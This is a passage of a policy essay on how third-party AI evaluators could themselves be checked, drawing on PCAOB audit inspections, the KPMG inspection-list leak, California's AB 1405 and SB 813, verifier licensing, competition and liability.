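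The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, has published a technical report on third-party assessments. It is a useful record of what members consider good practice, but it is not binding and lets each developer set its own thresholds. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include reviewers such as METR and Transluce, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. A reviewer that meets these conditions has a better chance of finding and reporting a problem, but two such reviewers could still score the same model differently.

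The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a draft guide in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. Unlike OpenAI, NIST is neutral here, and better statistics would help with noisy scores. But the guide is voluntary, and it covers only automated benchmarks, not studies of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, for example.

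Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers a company's management system for AI, including how the company assigns responsibility and handles risks. A certificate can show that a developer has a process for reviewing evaluation results, but not that any particular result is right. ISO is also developing a series of documents on testing AI systems. These apply to AI in general, and a test that suits a medical image classifier may be of little use for finding the upper limit of a hacking agent's abilities.

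None of these documents defines how much of an ability is too much, which is the central question in Anthropic's dispute. A technical committee could fix the baseline period and the index, but the threshold depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Developers currently set it for everyone, and California's plan for state-approved verification standards could eventually move some of that decision to a public body.

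Standards writers could make progress on the other gaps without waiting for that decision. They could require evaluators to choose their main way of counting cheating before a test and publish the alternatives beside it. They could also require two scores, one from a shared harness and one from the strongest harness available. Finally, they could require that people who did not write the tasks check a random sample of them. If 16 per cent of a set of 500 problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one faulty problem about 97 per cent of the time.

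## Who checks the reviewers

Someone who did not write a test can review it for faults, and someone else who took no part in that review can check the reviewer's work. No government routinely inspects the work of AI reviewers yet. American auditors have faced such inspections for more than 20 years, and researchers have studied whether the inspections improved audits.

### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

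American audit firms used to review each other. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report. For auditors of listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced these peer reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work, so an audit firm cannot punish the PCAOB by ending a contract.

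The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors pick most audits because something about them looks risky, and pick some at random. The firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors then read parts of the file on a finished audit and question the people who did the work, but they do not repeat the audit.

The published report names the audit firm but not its clients. Its most serious category covers audits in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence, though the client's accounts may still have been right. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

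In 2024 inspectors found the most serious kind of deficiency in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These figures probably overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors seek out risky ones to review. They also don't prove that audits improved by that much, because the mix of audits reviewed changes from year to year.

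The board can open a disciplinary case, fine a firm or its staff, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration, though an inspection does not itself lead to a fine. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff shared answers to internal training tests.

The board's position is less secure than its powers suggest. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate because it broke the rules on what such a bill may contain. The board's chair left that July, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members. An inspector of AI reviewers would also have to keep operating through changes of government.

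### Whether inspection improves audits

Foreign audit firms offer a useful comparison. If they audit companies listed in the United States, they must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but for years some governments, including China's, would not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries open to inspection with auditors in closed ones. Auditors that the board could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

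Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from countries that don't in ways that also affect audits, such as how well their courts work. Still, the firms in both groups had registered with the same board, so registration alone did not produce the better results.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used year-to-year differences in what inspectors wrote about each firm. Large American companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls as well as on their accounts. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of controls, the firm later gave more adverse opinions. The increase included clients whose accounts contained errors at the time and who therefore deserved an adverse opinion, so firms were probably not just trying to look strict. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that firms did more work.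 The method accounts for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year, so it provides stronger evidence than a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected auditors.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2020) found that once inspections of foreign auditors began, the auditors' clients raised more outside finance and invested more than comparable companies. Lenders and shareholders apparently trusted the accounts more. But they could have been reacting to the inspector's reputation, so the study is weaker evidence that the accounts became more accurate.

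Inspection reports seem to have had less influence on which auditors companies hire. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no sign that companies used the PCAOB's reports to choose better auditors. The improvement in audits therefore probably came from pressure on the audit firms, with little of it due to clients choosing better auditors.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

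Inspections work only if the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 KPMG, which wanted to improve its poor inspection record, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A second employee followed him to KPMG, and a third, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on the next two years' lists.

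KPMG staff went back over some of the audits on the 2016 list while they could still add documents to the files. In early 2017 a partner who learned about the latest list reported it, and KPMG told the board and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the leaks and separate cheating on internal training tests.

Suppose an AI evaluator has completed 20 reviews, ten of them with serious faults. An inspector who picks four at random will find two faulty ones on average, and will correctly estimate that half the reviews are faulty. If the evaluator knows which four the inspector has picked and repairs them first, the inspector will find nothing wrong, and the evaluator will get a clean record while about eight faulty reviews remain.

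An inspector of AI safety reviews would find it hard to keep its list of reviews to inspect secret, because so few people can do the work. It would have to recruit from evaluators, developers and government institutes, and many of its staff would later return to them. It could reduce the risk of leaks by choosing the reviews at the last moment and telling only two or three people. It could also require evaluators to lock their records as soon as they publish, so that a leaked list would be of little use.

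### California's register of AI auditors

California is the first American state to regulate AI reviewers in general, but neither of the laws its governor signed in September sets up routine inspections.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law that creates the register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must state which standards they use and their basis for claiming that their methods are accurate and reliable. The state will publish this information, apart from trade secrets, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

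The law bars an auditor from reviewing its own work or having an interest that could reasonably impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before working on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule, so the final text allows an auditor to apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

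An audit report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This would help readers, but the auditor need only give the report to the company it audited. The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, which would make later inspection possible.

The state may investigate when it receives a complaint, and can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law protects auditors' employees who report violations. These employees may be the only people who know, for example, that a colleague dropped a finding after a call from the developer. But a lenient review may please both the developer and the evaluator, and a system that relies on complaints will miss a review that everyone involved was happy with.

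Much AI evaluation may also fall outside the law. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A check of whether a developer followed its published safety framework could qualify, since California requires large developers to comply with theirs, but a test of how well a model can hack probably would not. An evaluator might be able to avoid registering by selling a capability test without examining the company's controls.

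### California's verification organisations

The companion law, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status that is harder to obtain. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. Applicants will have to show enough technical expertise and submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. They may charge market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. They must also have no operational dependence on the developer. METR could have trouble meeting this requirement if the agency counted access and free tokens as dependence.

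The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. These must cover conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, false statements and other conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence or integrity. Verifiers will report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. Developers do not have to hire a verifier.

The state's role shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a version that required the state to write standards for assessing AI models. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes audits against an "advanced safety standard" in an earlier text. The final law requires standards for the verifiers but lets each verifier propose how to test a model, so two designated verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

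The governor has since ordered the agency to move faster. It must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

### The November recommendations

The same order asked for advice on strengthening California's AI laws, including whether developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments should need outside verification, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. The advice came on 16 November 2026 in the report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". Its proposals would make California's optional system compulsory.

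California would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. Regulators would then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published study of the company's pace.

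CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so banning payments from developers would not remove that pressure. State assignment could remove it if developers had to give access to whichever verifier the state chose.

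The experts suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This could work against their other proposals, because it would widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a quick one. A 10 per cent surcharge would add $200,000 to a $2 million audit and $20,000 to a $200,000 one. It would also raise nothing from reviewers such as METR that work for free.

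None of this is law. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that legislators return on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger to the plan than Congress.

| System | Who may review | Checks on the reviewer's work | Reasons for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Registered audit firms | Inspection every year, or at least every three years | Breaches of auditing standards and related laws |
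| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Registered AI auditors, for covered audits | Investigation after a complaint | Any violation of the law |
| California SB 813 | Anyone; the state designates those that show expertise | Annual report by the verifier on its methods and funding | Procedures due by 2028 |
| California's November proposals | Licensed verifiers | Regulators receive unredacted findings | Too little independence or expertise |

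### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body closer to the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke a reviewer's accreditation. It would write its own standards so that it could keep up with the technology, and the government would give them final approval. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A group could hold an endorsement for biology without claiming expertise in hacking, which suits a field where SecureBio and METR do different work.

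They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public research on how many audits take place and how good they are, which could begin without a new law. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests an even simpler start. She told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to handle both accreditation and funding.

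Evaluators' judgements of each other would be useful, but the accountants' experience is a reason not to rely on them. Evaluators in a small field share friends and funders, and may expect the group they criticise this year to review them next year. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. They know the work well, but their organisations would be among the first the new body inspected, which is a good reason to have the government approve the body's standards.

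An inspector could not simply copy the PCAOB's methods, since capability evaluation lacks the settled criteria that accounting has. If METR judged that a model fell short of a threshold, an inspector might have no rule for saying that METR was wrong. But many faults in a review have nothing to do with the threshold. The inspector could ask:

- Did the reviewer count every attempt and keep the transcripts?
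- Which records did the developer refuse to hand over, and did the report mention this?
- What changed between the first draft and the published version, and who asked for the change?
- Did anyone on the team own shares in the developer or apply for a job there?

The third question could be the most valuable because, in DeAngelo's terms, it is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer discovered a problem and kept quiet, which no outsider can see from a published report. The inspector would need access to the developer's confidential information in the reviewer's files, so the developer would have to trust more people with it. Reading the files at the reviewer's office would limit the risk.

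### Should private verifiers compete?

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that supported SB 813. He wants the government to set the level of safety AI must achieve and to license private organisations to verify that developers achieve it. Competition would give verifiers a reason to invent better tests, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to ensure the required outcomes. Freedman argues this would "insulate the facts" from politics.

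The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. Under their plan, governments would require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator of their choice. In Fathom's version, developers volunteer and get some protection from lawsuits in return. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised California in November. The licensed verifiers in that report fit her approach, but the suggestion that the state might assign them departs from it, since her plan lets companies choose.

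Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed" because a verifier that takes longer or demands more than the government's minimum will lose customers to a quicker, cheaper one. He compares such verifiers to the rating agencies that banks paid to assess packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If an agency wouldn't give the top grade, the banks went to another. Those agencies had government approval too. The penalties they faced came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten them, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once.

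Scholl thinks buyers don't always correct this. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyer, so a company that buys an AI system may see light testing as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Scholl also doubts that private verifiers would keep politics out. He points out that people still fight over vaccines even though vaccines are safe.

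The inspection studies show that Scholl's conclusion is too strong. The auditors that DeFond and Lennox studied compete for clients and are paid by them, but they still gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their work. Reviewers in that position can still be strict if someone checks their work and can punish them.

But the same studies support Scholl's case against a system that offers only licences and competition. The foreign auditors that could not be inspected were registered and had competitors, yet their audits were worse. Companies also did not appear to use inspection reports to pick better auditors, so there is little reason to expect developers to seek out the strictest verifier. The rating agencies fit this pattern too. They had official status for decades, but the SEC had little power to supervise them until a 2006 law, which forbade it to regulate the substance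 of their ratings.

Another weakness of judging verifiers by outcomes is that disasters are rare. Suppose a careless verifier approves models that have a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a visible catastrophe. The chance that a catastrophe exposes the verifier within five years is only about 10 per cent, and by then the harm has happened. If 30 per cent of its reviews contain serious faults, an inspector who reads five at random has an 83 per cent chance of finding a faulty one. The FRONTIER Act bill would revoke a verifier's licence after models it had verified fell short. That is a strong threat, but it would work better alongside inspections that don't wait for a failure.

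The main unsolved problem for Freedman is how verifiers are chosen. Scholl says that assigning them at random, to stop developers from choosing lenient ones, would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. He is right if assignments are purely random. A state could keep some of the competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose work did well in inspections. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the inspector, and developers would have no say. This depends on the inspector being able to recognise good work. For now, it is much easier to judge records and procedures than to judge whether a model could do more than it showed.

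### Liability and safe harbour

Investors who lose money may also sue a careless auditor, but penalties for bad audits can be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000.

Legal liability is hard to use as a check on AI reviewers because the possible harm is so large. Illinois treats $1 billion in damage as one mark of a catastrophe. METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments, which would cover about 7 per cent of that loss if a court took all of it. Liability for more than a small nonprofit can pay doesn't deter it further, but could scare it out of the work altogether. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

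A court could reasonably hold a reviewer liable for claiming to have read transcripts it never opened, or for hiding that it had received a payment from the developer. It would be much harder to decide whether a reviewer was negligent in missing an ability that nobody else had found either. Liability for every missed ability would encourage reviewers to write long disclaimers or to say that every model has reached every threshold.

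A legal safe harbour protects someone who follows certain rules. An early version of SB 813 offered one to developers. If an approved organisation had certified a model before it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The final law drops this presumption, and an audit carried out to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

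The change removes a strong reason for developers to hire a verifier, but it also makes lenient verifiers less valuable to them. Suppose a certificate would cut the damages a developer expects to pay from $50 million to $25 million. The developer would gain up to $25 million whether the review took three months or three days, so it would prefer the verifier most likely to grant the certificate. A presumption of this kind would be safer if the state chose the verifier and inspected its work. California's version lacked those checks, so legislators were probably right to drop it.

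Reviewers may need protection from developers. Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards to test them may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* says that a June 2025 report commissioned by California's governor found that companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers", and that it supported a safe harbour for independent evaluation.

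Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want victims to still have someone to sue. An inspector could enforce the best-practices condition. If it found that an evaluator had ignored the rules, the evaluator would lose its protection as well as its accreditation.
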